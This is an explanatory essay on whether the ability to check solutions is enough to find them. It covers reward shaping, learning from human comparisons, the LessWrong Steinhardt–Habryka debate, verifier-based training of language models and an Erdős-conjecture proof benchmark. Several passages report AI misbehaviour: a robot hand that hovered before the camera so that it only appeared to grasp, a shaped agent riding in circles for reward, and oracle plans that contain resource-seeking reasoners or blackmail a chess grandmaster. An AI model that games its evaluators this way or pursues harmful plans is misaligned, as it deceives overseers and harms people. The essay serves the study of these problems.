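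The comparisons also worked because the network could generalise from 900 judgements to movements that the person never saw. Such generalisation depends on what the network can represent. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that the Hopper robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A network that scored each moment without using what came before failed at the same task, because the reward depends on how many times the robot has already turned over.

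Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks the robot learnt better from human comparisons than from the task's own reward rule, perhaps because people gave more credit for useful progress. But people can also give credit by mistake. In one task described by OpenAI, a robot hand learnt to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

### Credit for intermediate steps

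Designers of reinforcement learning systems have long added rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping, but this can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learnt to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

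For example, an agent might move along a row of squares with a goal at one end. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for the step into the goal. A bonus of 3 points for each step forward is meant to speed up learning, but one step forward and one back now earn 3 − 2 = 1 point. The agent can repeat these two steps forever, and will eventually collect more points than it would by reaching the goal.

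Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in. A move from s to s′ then earns the additional reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies its rewards once for every step it has to wait for them. If γ = 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each square, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3. Going forward and back now costs 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

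The guarantee is that the same ways of behaving are best with or without the bonus. When γ = 1, the bonuses along a route add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every route from the same start to the same goal therefore receives the same total bonus, and the ranking of the routes does not change. The same cancellation works with discounting. Klassen notes that the bonus also preserves nearly optimal behaviour. Ng and colleagues prove that no other form of bonus has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour unchanged in a particular task.

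The guarantee doesn't cover speed, which depends on the choice of potential. The ideal potential for each state is its optimal value, the most reward the agent can expect from there. In the row of squares, these values are 100 for the square next to the goal, then 99, 98 and so on, and 0 for the goal itself. A step from a square worth 98 to one worth 99 then earns −1 + 99 − 98 = 0, while a step back from 98 to 97 earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The agent can find the best route by taking whichever step earns more immediately. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a standard algorithm for computing values finishes after a single round with this ideal potential, but a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration.

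However, anyone who knows these values has already solved the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this a circular problem and proposes using the agent's current estimates instead. More often, the designer supplies a rough guess. For a robot whose moves on a grid succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The designer needs to know where the goal is and how reliable the moves are, but not the best move from every square.

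### Is this still verification?

One objection to all these examples is that a device that reports which dial is right, or which move brings a robot closer to its goal, does more than check solutions and is already part of a method for finding them. If so, fast searches that rely on such feedback don't show that a verifier alone is enough.

Research on reward shaping directly supports the objection. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent that receives a potential-based bonus learns exactly as it would if it received no bonus but started with the potential added to its estimates of how good each action is. The bonus therefore has the same effect as advance knowledge of the answer, even though it looks like feedback from the task. The decider for formulas supports the objection even more clearly, since a short loop of questions turns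 it into a solver.

Counterexamples can also supply the solution. A verifier could show that a delivery tour is not the shortest by presenting a shorter one. If distances are in whole kilometres, each counterexample shortens the tour by at least one kilometre, so a driver who starts with a tour of 1,000 kilometres and just accepts each correction would reach the shortest tour, of 742 kilometres, after at most 258 counterexamples.

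The objection fails for the program that returns the larger of two numbers. The input x = 0, y = 1 shows that a program is wrong, and a verifier can find it without knowing how to write a correct one. The person who compared clips of the robot also did not need to know which forces to apply to its joints. A useful test is therefore how much the supplier of the feedback must know beyond how to recognise a solution. The optimal values require a complete solution, the distance on a grid requires a little knowledge, and the counterexample requires none.

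Some feedback needs no extra computation because the verifier produces it anyway. If a solver tries a = b = c = true in the formula above, three of the four brackets hold and only "not a or not c" fails. A verifier that evaluates every bracket could report this instead of just "no", and it would still be a verifier by any reasonable standard. The report narrows the next change to a or c, and changing a gives the solution. This feedback helps less than the clicks of the lock because brackets share variables. Changing c instead would fix the last bracket but break the third, and in a large formula such conflicts can continue indefinitely.

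Jha and Seshia note that machine learning traditionally treats the source of answers as a fixed part of the problem, while program synthesis treats its design as part of the solution. Both conventions are reasonable, but the claim that a verifier is enough means something different under each. A programmer who builds a tool to find counterexamples has already done part of the solving, even if the tool contains no information about correct programs.

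The value of feedback also depends on who receives it. An error message that names the faulty line helps a programmer who understands it, but anyone else learns from it only that the program failed. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for methods that train a model to imitate the answers it gives after seeing feedback. Its central assumption is that the model does at least as well with the feedback as without it. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect the imitation to improve the model.

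## The dispute over joining a judge of plans to an optimiser

Alignment researchers argued on the forum LessWrong about how far a judge of plans could guide a search for good ones. The argument took place under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the user Raemon that paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The post's title originally ended in "Consequentialism". A participant in a discussion on the forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* explains this use of the word as means-ends reasoning, or choosing what to do by predicting the consequences. It is distinct from the ethical theory of the same name.

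Suppose people ask an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth imagines a list of all the plans that would probably work. He argues that in most of them some means-ends reasoner acquires resources, because resources help with almost any goal. He argues that most of these plans also harm people, because a means-ends reasoner takes few bits to describe and human values take a great many. The list would look like this before any AI chose from it, so an oracle with no aims of its own could still return a harmful plan. Wentworth thinks that people who attribute the problem to the AI making the decisions overlook the "raw difficulty of the search".

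There are infinitely many plans, so a claim about "most plans" depends on how one weights them. One commenter suggested limiting the claim to simple plans. For every plan to "build a powerful reasoner and give it the problem", there is another that spells out everything the reasoner would have done, but this second plan may be far longer. Levin's search favours short programs, and a similar weighting would favour plans that delegate. An AI trained on human writing might weight plans quite differently, and the number of plans someone has to read depends on the base rate of the proposer in use.

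Raemon has two doubts about the obvious reply that people could read the plans and reject the harmful ones. People might not recognise a harmful plan, and they might have to read a great many plans to reach a good one. The commenters mainly argued about the number of plans, and they assumed that somebody could tell good plans from bad.

### Seven bits or thirty-three

LessWrong's page *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* shows that the two main opponents were the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt) and Oliver Habryka (habryka), who leads the team that runs the site.

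Steinhardt did not see why it mattered whether 1% of plans were good or only 0.00000001%. He wrote that given any method for distinguishing good plans from bad, "you can chain it with an optimizer" to find the good ones even if they are rare. He thought the main difficulty was generating enough bits of selection, and he saw no clear qualitative difference between the 7 bits needed at 1% and the 33 needed at 0.00000001%. He said he would be surprised if a method reached 50 bits and then met a fundamental obstacle.

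The smaller percentage is the base rate of the ten-dial lock. A burglar who can only test settings needs about a hundred tests for 7 bits and ten billion for 33 bits. The difference between 7 and 33 bits is small only if the work grows in proportion to the number of bits, and it is enormous if each bit doubles the work.

Habryka asked how the scheme would work if judging a plan meant thinking about its consequences for ten hours. Steinhardt proposed the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which a network trained to imitate the judge guides the search. He thought current versions could easily supply 33 bits. Habryka replied that he would need to sample 10^8 plans to expect even one he approved of, and that judging them would take about 100,000 years.

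| Share of good plans | Bits of selection | Plans judged per good one, on average | Time at ten hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 6 weeks |
| 0.000001% | 26.6 | 10^8 | 114,000 years |
| 0.00000001% | 33.2 | 10^10 | 11.4 million years |

Habryka's figure is the one in the middle row, apparently because he overlooked the percent sign in Steinhardt's 0.00000001%. The correct figure is a hundred times worse for Steinhardt. Even a million judges working day and night would need more than eleven years to find one good plan.

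A network that imitated the judge could remove most of this cost. If it took a millisecond per plan, a single computer would get through ten billion plans in 116 days. But somebody has to train the network first, and if the judge only approves or refuses, the training data will consist almost entirely of refusals. A network can match a thousand refusals perfectly by refusing everything. (It would also have to make hardly any false acceptances, a difficulty that another commenter raised.)

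### What a judge can report besides refusal

Steinhardt accepted the calculation for a judge who gives only a yes or a no, but said that in practice the judge would rank the plans and the search would move towards the better ones. He cited the backflip that Christiano and colleagues had taught a simulated robot through comparisons. He added that a judge could also mark which part of a plan was unacceptable, and that a very sophisticated AI might predict which plans people would approve of without having seen an approved one, because it modelled people accurately.

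Habryka answered that this changed the problem quite a bit. He agreed that ranking would help, but guessed that it would not yield 33 bits in any reasonable time if each evaluation took ten hours.

The arithmetic gives only a minimum number of comparisons, so it doesn't settle the dispute. A comparison with two possible outcomes supplies at most one bit, so 33.2 bits require at least 34 comparisons, or about two weeks' work if each takes ten hours. A real search would need more, and how many more depends on whether the better of two bad plans is usually closer to a good one. Neither man offered evidence about whether this is true of plans. The better of two bad backflips was usually closer to a good one, but ranking proposed divisors of 1,001 by their remainders was misleading.

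Steinhardt then agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic and gave even odds that the true requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Generating candidates and filtering them is hopeless on that scale, so his case depends entirely on graded feedback. A requirement of 1,000 bits corresponds to about 10^301 candidates. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested 10^20 candidates a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered only about 390 bits.

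With good enough feedback, these numbers are manageable. On a lock that clicks when a dial is right, 1,000 bits correspond to about 301 dials, which take at most 2,709 tests. At ten hours a test, one judge would finish in about three years. For 100,000 bits, which take at most about 271,000 tests, one judge would need about 310 years and a hundred judges about three. The backflip took about 900 comparisons with four possible answers each, so the person supplied at most about 1,800 bits.

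Steinhardt expected that a method that reached 100 bits would then face only obstacles of engineering and cost. That is reasonable if plans resemble this lock, but they may not, because the parts of a plan depend on one another. For example, no one can judge the step "hire 500 chemists" without knowing what the chemists will make. Habryka was more hopeful about detailed feedback on how a plan works than about ranking, but he doubted that anyone would find out how to give it.

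Another commenter thought that even 10^50 bad plans for each good one might be too few, and gave the example of a toy world where an agent changes pixels on a screen for 50 steps. If it changes a particular pixel first, none of its later choices matter, but if it changes a different one, 10^196 sequences of observations remain possible. When preferences over whole sequences are shuffled at random, at most about one in 10^196 strictly favours giving up all later choice. That is about 651 bits, still below Steinhardt's range. The ratio also counts shuffled preferences rather than plans that a trained system proposes, so it is little help in estimating the base rate in the dispute.

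### When rare successes are only luck

Habryka's other main objection was that an AI may fail for a structural reason. He imagined a Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert AI. He said its makers could not necessarily turn it into one that wins half of them, even though the gap was "only 33 bits of information". (A win rate of one in 100,000 corresponds to about 17 bits.) The few wins might be due to luck, and a program trained to imitate them would not necessarily learn to play well.

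Go programs have learnt from wins and losses alone, but mainly by playing against versions of themselves. They won about half of these games, so successes were never rare. It is much less obvious what series of easier challenges would serve the same purpose for a task such as curing cancer.

Habryka applied the analogy to an AI that solves problems by proposing plans that contain means-ends reasoners. It might occasionally find by chance a plan that works without one, but that would not let it produce such plans reliably. He expected that getting them reliably would require sampling at least something like 10,000 plans or making the AI drastically worse at its task.

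Steinhardt asked which costs Habryka had in mind, and suggested combining two. Let F(x) measure how badly a plan x does by the system's original objective, and A(x) how strongly people disapprove of it. The system can then minimise

F(x) + c × A(x),

with c raised until the system pays enough attention to approval. Suppose three plans have these costs:

| Plan | F | A | Total if c = 0.1 | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 2 |
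|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 20 | **3** | 21 | 41 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | **8** | 13 |
| R | 10 | 1 | 10.1 | 11 | **12** |

Raising c moves the choice from P to Q to R, so people can decide how much performance to give up for approval. Steinhardt called this approximately the same as finding the most approved plan with F below some limit. But varying c can miss plans that setting a limit would find. A plan with F = 6 and A = 4 would be the most approved plan with F no higher than 6, but no value of c would select it.

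Habryka replied that he had meant how much computing was needed. If a system is right once in 100 million attempts and somebody can tell when it is right, a billion attempts will almost certainly include a right answer, but they will take a billion times as long as one attempt. If an answer costs a dollar to compute and one in a billion is right, he did not expect anyone to get the price of a right answer down to nearly a dollar.

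Steinhardt's formula describes the plan to look for and leaves the search to an optimiser, so it does not address how much computation the search takes. Training might address this by doing the search once, so that later answers take little computation. This works only if the system learns something from its successes that carries over to new problems, and Habryka's Go example casts doubt on that.

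### From every problem to typical problems

Habryka thought that the general claim, that anyone who can recognise good plans can find them, assumed away a substantial part of the P versus NP problem. Steinhardt considered this a bad analogy. He said that a lack of approved examples is a statistical problem, whereas P versus NP is about computation. He also said that intuitions from complexity theory would have misled people about machine learning over the previous decade. Training a neural network is a non-convex optimisation problem, meaning that the error to be reduced can have many local minima. Such problems are NP-hard in the worst case, yet training generally works.

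He was right that worst-case theory is a poor guide here, but Habryka's objection does not depend on it. The proof of the limit on opening the silent lock holds whether or not P = NP. Hash functions, which Habryka also mentioned, are an even better counterexample, because they seem hard to reverse even in typical cases and anyone can make millions of training examples by hashing known texts. Yet no published method of reversing them does much better than guessing.

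Steinhardt also argued that Habryka's reasoning would imply that machine learning in general is impossible. That does not follow, because Habryka denied only that good judgement is enough for every problem, and agreed that it had been enough for many.

Steinhardt then said that he had meant his claim to apply to the large majority of problems typical of machine learning, not to all problems. He believed that people who can tell good answers from bad ones on those problems can find good ones with some engineering. His reasons were that non-convex optimisation generally works and that researchers have many techniques, which keep improving, for tasks in which success is rare.

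Habryka doubted that removing a system's reliance on optimisers was a typical problem of this kind, and he thought most real-world tasks did not follow the rule. He wrote that it was easy to tell whether a self-driving car had crashed, a novel was as good as Harry Potter or an AI had hacked a computer, but hard to build systems that avoided the crash, wrote the novel or did the hacking. These examples reflect what AI could do when he wrote, and the hacking example is now out of date.

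They are also less clear than he suggested, because judging sometimes takes a lot of work. A crash is easy to see, but showing that a car crashes less than once in a million miles takes well over a million miles of driving. Readers need many hours to judge a novel, and they disagree about its quality.

Habryka said that machine learning had succeeded on the few problems for which being able to recognise a good answer had turned out to be nearly enough to find one. This explanation is harder to answer. If researchers call a problem typical of machine learning because their methods solved it, Steinhardt's narrowed claim is close to true by definition. To test the claim, researchers would have to choose the problems before trying to solve them.

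The original claim, that any method of telling good plans from bad is enough to find good ones, is false if the search has to use a practical amount of computation. The narrowed claim is still plausible for tasks where a judge can grade failures and the grades lead towards a solution. The exchange did not settle whether planning is such a task. Habryka ended by saying he was genuinely confused about when Steinhardt's rule holds.

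### Replacing the cancer cure with a game of chess

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned Wentworth's argument on different grounds in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* The post grew out of a debate between Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that means-ends reasoning is central to the danger of AI. In his comment, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks. The first were winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Later ones included founding a billion-dollar company and solving the alignment problem, and the last was taking over the galaxy.

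The argument clearly fails for chess, since people have built programs that beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for the galaxy. Because the wording is identical in every version, he asked what made curing cancer one of the dangerous cases.

One commenter answered that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the threshold should be that level of difficulty rather than half or ten times it. Another commenter admitted that no one knows the exact threshold.

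Other replies explained that chess programs are safe because their designers can describe every possible move and the program can propose nothing else. An oracle that knew about the outside world could consider other actions. One commenter imagined it advising a player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, as a hint that the player knew about an affair and would reveal it if the grandmaster won. The grandmaster would then try to lose gracefully. A verifier that checks only who won would accept this plan as readily as one that won through good play. Newell and Simon's account implies that the range of candidates defines part of the goal, as it does in a chess program by excluding blackmail.

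Another commenter applied the same idea to engineering. They argued that it should be safe to use unlimited computing power to search every arrangement of 100 atoms for the smallest working logic gate, but that a search over much larger arrangements might return a computer running an AI.

Ngo agreed that a highly intelligent system that strongly pursued goals would be dangerous when given almost any task, including chess. He wanted to know how strongly the first AI able to do a given useful task would pursue goals. He argued that evolution had strongly shaped humans to pursue goals, so an AI might surpass them at many intellectual tasks while pursuing goals much less strongly. He hoped that early systems would be much better at science than at taking over the world, but he expected this reasoning to stop being useful once systems became general enough.

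His substitution shows that Wentworth's argument needs a further premise about which tasks are hard enough, or open enough to the world, to make dangerous plans likely, though not that an optimiser can cure cancer as safely as it can play chess.

### Plans too long to write out

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a different reason why a hard task might require a means-ends reasoner. In his comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A biologist's plan would have to include a next experiment for each possible result of the previous one, so the number of branches would grow quickly. Similarly, if Black has about 30 legal replies at each turn in chess, a plan for 40 moves has to cover roughly 30^40, or 10^59, sequences.

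Time runs out as well as memory. A surprising result may call for new concepts, so whoever wrote the full plan would have to work out in advance what to make of results that will never occur. A reasoner avoids this by thinking only about what actually happens. Soares therefore describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans, which leaves an oracle with four possible outputs:

- It finds no plan.
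- It runs out of memory and time.
- It proposes a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold.
- It asks for continual observations and returns one action at a time, which people will by default be unable to interpret.

He wrote that the oracle is practically useless in the first two cases. In the third, people have to align the reasoner, and in the fourth, they have to align the oracle itself.

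Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, was not sure how general this was. He thought there might be instructions short enough for a person to read that would let someone beat one particular chess expert at least once. Two others, Martin Randall and Rafael Harth, discussed whether an oracle could write a book that let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, by steering Carlsen through a line of predictable replies.

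A sequence of replies soon becomes hard to predict, even when each reply is highly predictable. If each of 40 replies is 98% certain, the whole line comes up only 45% of the time. Randall looked for a real opening with forced replies and found one in which Black's first six moves had frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%. The product is about 20%, and most of the game is still to come after those six moves. Harth agreed that this approach would not work.

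Soares conceded to Korzekwa that a plan can be compressed to some degree without a full reasoner. He had also accepted from the start that enormous amounts of fast trial and error might produce a cure for cancer. His argument therefore applies to tasks whose later steps depend on discoveries that nobody can foresee or skip. He knew of no pivotal act (an action large enough to change humanity's strategic position) that seemed easy enough to avoid the problem, but he encouraged people to look for one.

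For such tasks, the judge may learn little even from ten hours of careful reading. A plan to run a program and follow its advice is short, but its quality depends on what the program will advise after experiments that nobody has done yet. The judge has to assess the program's behaviour for every result it might receive, which is as hard as checking a specification that begins "for every list". Ranking such plans or marking their faulty parts does not help much if the judge cannot foresee their results. By contrast, people can test a chess program by letting it play a thousand games and counting the wins, because a lost game does no harm.

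## What trained systems find when their answers can be checked

In the end, Steinhardt claimed only that a good judge is enough for problems typical of machine learning. AI researchers have since made similar claims and listed the conditions under which they expect those claims to hold.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law" with two parts. The easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

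1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly argues that training can produce a neural network that does a verifiable task extremely well, because success depends on how far an AI can "practice" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system must be able to make many attempts efficiently, receive an automatic reward for each one, and start again afterwards, as a chess program does when it begins a new game.

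Reversing the hash function SHA-256 meets all of Karpathy's conditions and the first four of Wei's, yet it remains infeasible. It fails Wei's fifth condition because the hash of a wrong text does not show how close that text is to a right one. Wei notes that most benchmarks fail this condition too, and that researchers can get a graded score by averaging yes/no results over many problems. The average can separate a model that solves 20% of the problems from one that solves 30%, but it would not help with hash reversal, where every model would score zero.

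The law might not cover hash functions, since it is limited to tasks that are "possible to solve". But then, as with Steinhardt's "typical" problems, nobody can tell whether the law covers a task until someone has solved it.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. They also leave out tasks like hash reversal, which would be useless as a benchmark because every system would fail.

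### How training uses the check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is the main way of training language models on tasks with an automatic check. It resembles the training of the backflipping robot, except that a program takes the place of the person. One round has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, say eight. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
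2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In maths, the program usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs tests.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the answers that passed become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on a number called the advantage. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the advantage of answer i is

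A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + ε),

where r_i is its reward, m is the average reward of the group, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a group of eight, this gives the following values:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
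| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If only one of eight answers is right, training strongly reinforces it. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. If the base rate is 1 in 10^10, as on the ten-dial lock, only about one group of eight in 1.25 billion will contain a right answer.

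The check may also include the answer itself. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes two situations. Some programming tasks come with tests, so the verifier works on the problem that someone wants to solve. In competition maths, the verifier needs an answer key, because without one, deciding whether "204" is the right answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Somebody has already solved the training problems, and the hope is that the model will learn something that also works on problems without a key.

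Kim describes both cases as searches with a verifier. The first is a search for a solution, and the second is a search for a policy, a way of answering that gets all the training problems right. The verifier can confirm that a policy works on those problems, but not that it will work on others.

### Success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

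1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts | p = 10^−3 | p = 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1 in 39 million |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1 in a million |

A thousand attempts will probably solve the first problem and almost certainly not the second.

A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A user must still identify the correct answer among those attempts, so a high pass@256 is useful only with a good verifier.

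### Better odds or new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to ask whether this kind of training teaches models anything new. On six maths benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems, they compared models before and after training. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Both versions of each model received the same prompts, with no worked examples. The researchers made similar comparisons in programming and reasoning about images.

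The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, for instance, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises seven of them to 100% but lowers the other three to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 70%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model scores about 99%, but the trained one still scores 70%.

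Yue and colleagues conclude that training concentrated the models' output on solutions they could already produce. The original models also assigned reasonably high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems that models could solve.

A model with hundreds of attempts may hit on the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest arithmetic problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The original model had solved 25 of these and had given at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. The trained model had done so for 23 out of 25. On a competition set, the original model gave sound derivations for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. These samples are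 small, but they suggest that luck explains little of the result.

It is less clear what it means to say that a model "could already" solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that words drawn at random would eventually form a correct solution too, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. That is true for a researcher with an answer key, but a user who asks once and cannot check the answer gains a great deal when the success rate rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2. Habryka had doubted that anyone could get a right answer with little more computation than a single attempt takes when only one attempt in a billion is right. Training can roughly achieve this for problems where one attempt in tens or hundreds is right to begin with.

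The results may also depend on how the models were trained. One of the programming models was trained on only 12,000 problems. Cai and colleagues cite later work with more favourable results, including a study in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. They also cite studies that found better results when they judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. The method therefore does not always produce the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

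The starting model must still give the right answers a workable probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and the verifier cannot reduce that number. But training on other problems can raise p. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will then get all ten right once in 10^10 attempts on average. If training on easier problems that need only one or two of these steps raises each success rate to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right becomes 0.9^10, or 35%. Like the clicks on the lock, the easier problems let the model learn each step separately. This works only if some easier problems share steps with the hard one.

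### Problems on which every attempt fails

Cai and colleagues tried to make such problems useful for training. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated the following procedure three times:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, with three separate runs. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. A stronger model writes detailed solutions to 20 problems. Ten of these took the model more than 32 attempts, and the other ten defeated it but seemed to be only just out of reach. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
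3. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, on a range of problems chosen so that enough of them are already solvable. If most problems are beyond the model, the range includes easier ones, because otherwise too many groups would contain only failures.

The researchers then tested the models on two years of the AIME, an American competition, and on a set of 500 other problems. Average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. On an AIME set of 30 problems, a gain of 9.8 points means solving about three more problems.

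This shows that a little help can be enough for a model to start solving problems on which its every attempt had failed. But the help came from a teacher that could write out solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that a verifier alone would have been enough. The base rate could also be above zero even if 256 attempts fail. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 46% chance that all 768 attempts across the three runs fail.

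Comparing failures with one another can also provide a signal without a teacher. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each prompt, the judge compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's reward is the share of the others it beats. In a group of eight, a story that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7. The rewards differ unless every story wins equally often, so a group of eight bad stories still gives a direction for improvement.

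The judge begins with one criterion, and the researchers add another every 100 training steps, giving the newest one half the weight. People preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original in 70.5% of comparisons. (When the researchers used a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the scores kept rising after the stories had stopped improving.)

### Searching for answers to open problems

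A computer can check proposed answers to some open problems. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can confirm that the hexagons in a proposed arrangement don't overlap and measure the hexagon around them. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, searches for such answers by evolution, keeping candidates that score well and producing new ones from them. Wei calls it "a very clever instantiation of guess-and-check" and says that it has led to several mathematical and practical advances. Unlike in training, finding one good arrangement is a success even if the system learns nothing that helps with another problem.

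Wei says the hexagon problem meets all five of his conditions, which is true if the aim is to beat the best known arrangement. But, as with the shortest tour, the verifier cannot confirm that an arrangement is the best possible.

Solving most open problems in mathematics means proving a general statement, not finding an object. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to make known. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the most difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom make solutions checkable by requiring a proof in the language Lean.

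An AI system works on each conjecture with Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It can test drafts in Lean before submitting a proof, so it gets much more feedback than a final yes or no. When it submits a proof, a separate program called Comparator checks that the statement is identical to the official one, that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and that every step passes Lean's core checker. Comparator runs where the AI system cannot tamper with it.

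The system may prove either the conjecture or its negation. This avoids a weakness of an earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which asks for objects that a program can check. If no such object exists, the task is impossible, and the verifier cannot be used to show that. The benchmark's makers estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason.

Five AI models each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Some of Astra's attempts exceeded the spending limit, reaching as much as $572, because Epoch AI did not yet know its prices and had tracked its spending using a cheaper model's prices. Astra also found a third solution, but Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded it because it had cost $405.

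Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, shows why a proof can be necessary. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that if a set of n numbers has this property, its largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. No single set can refute this, because the conjecture could still hold with a smaller fraction. Astra proved that for every fraction, however small, there are sets with this property whose largest number is below that fraction of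 2^n. The proof does not establish how large those sets must be.

The successes were very unevenly spread. Astra solved two problems on every attempt but failed all 172 attempts at 56 others, with two to five attempts at each. If Astra could solve a problem in one attempt out of three, it would still fail three attempts in a row 30% of the time, so it may be able to solve a few of the 56. If it could solve all 56 at that rate, the chance of 172 failures would be about 1 in 10^30.

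All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Repeating attempts makes sense for problems like 548 and 571. At $300 an attempt, the first success would cost around $300,000 on average for a problem where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and $3 trillion where one in 10^10 does.

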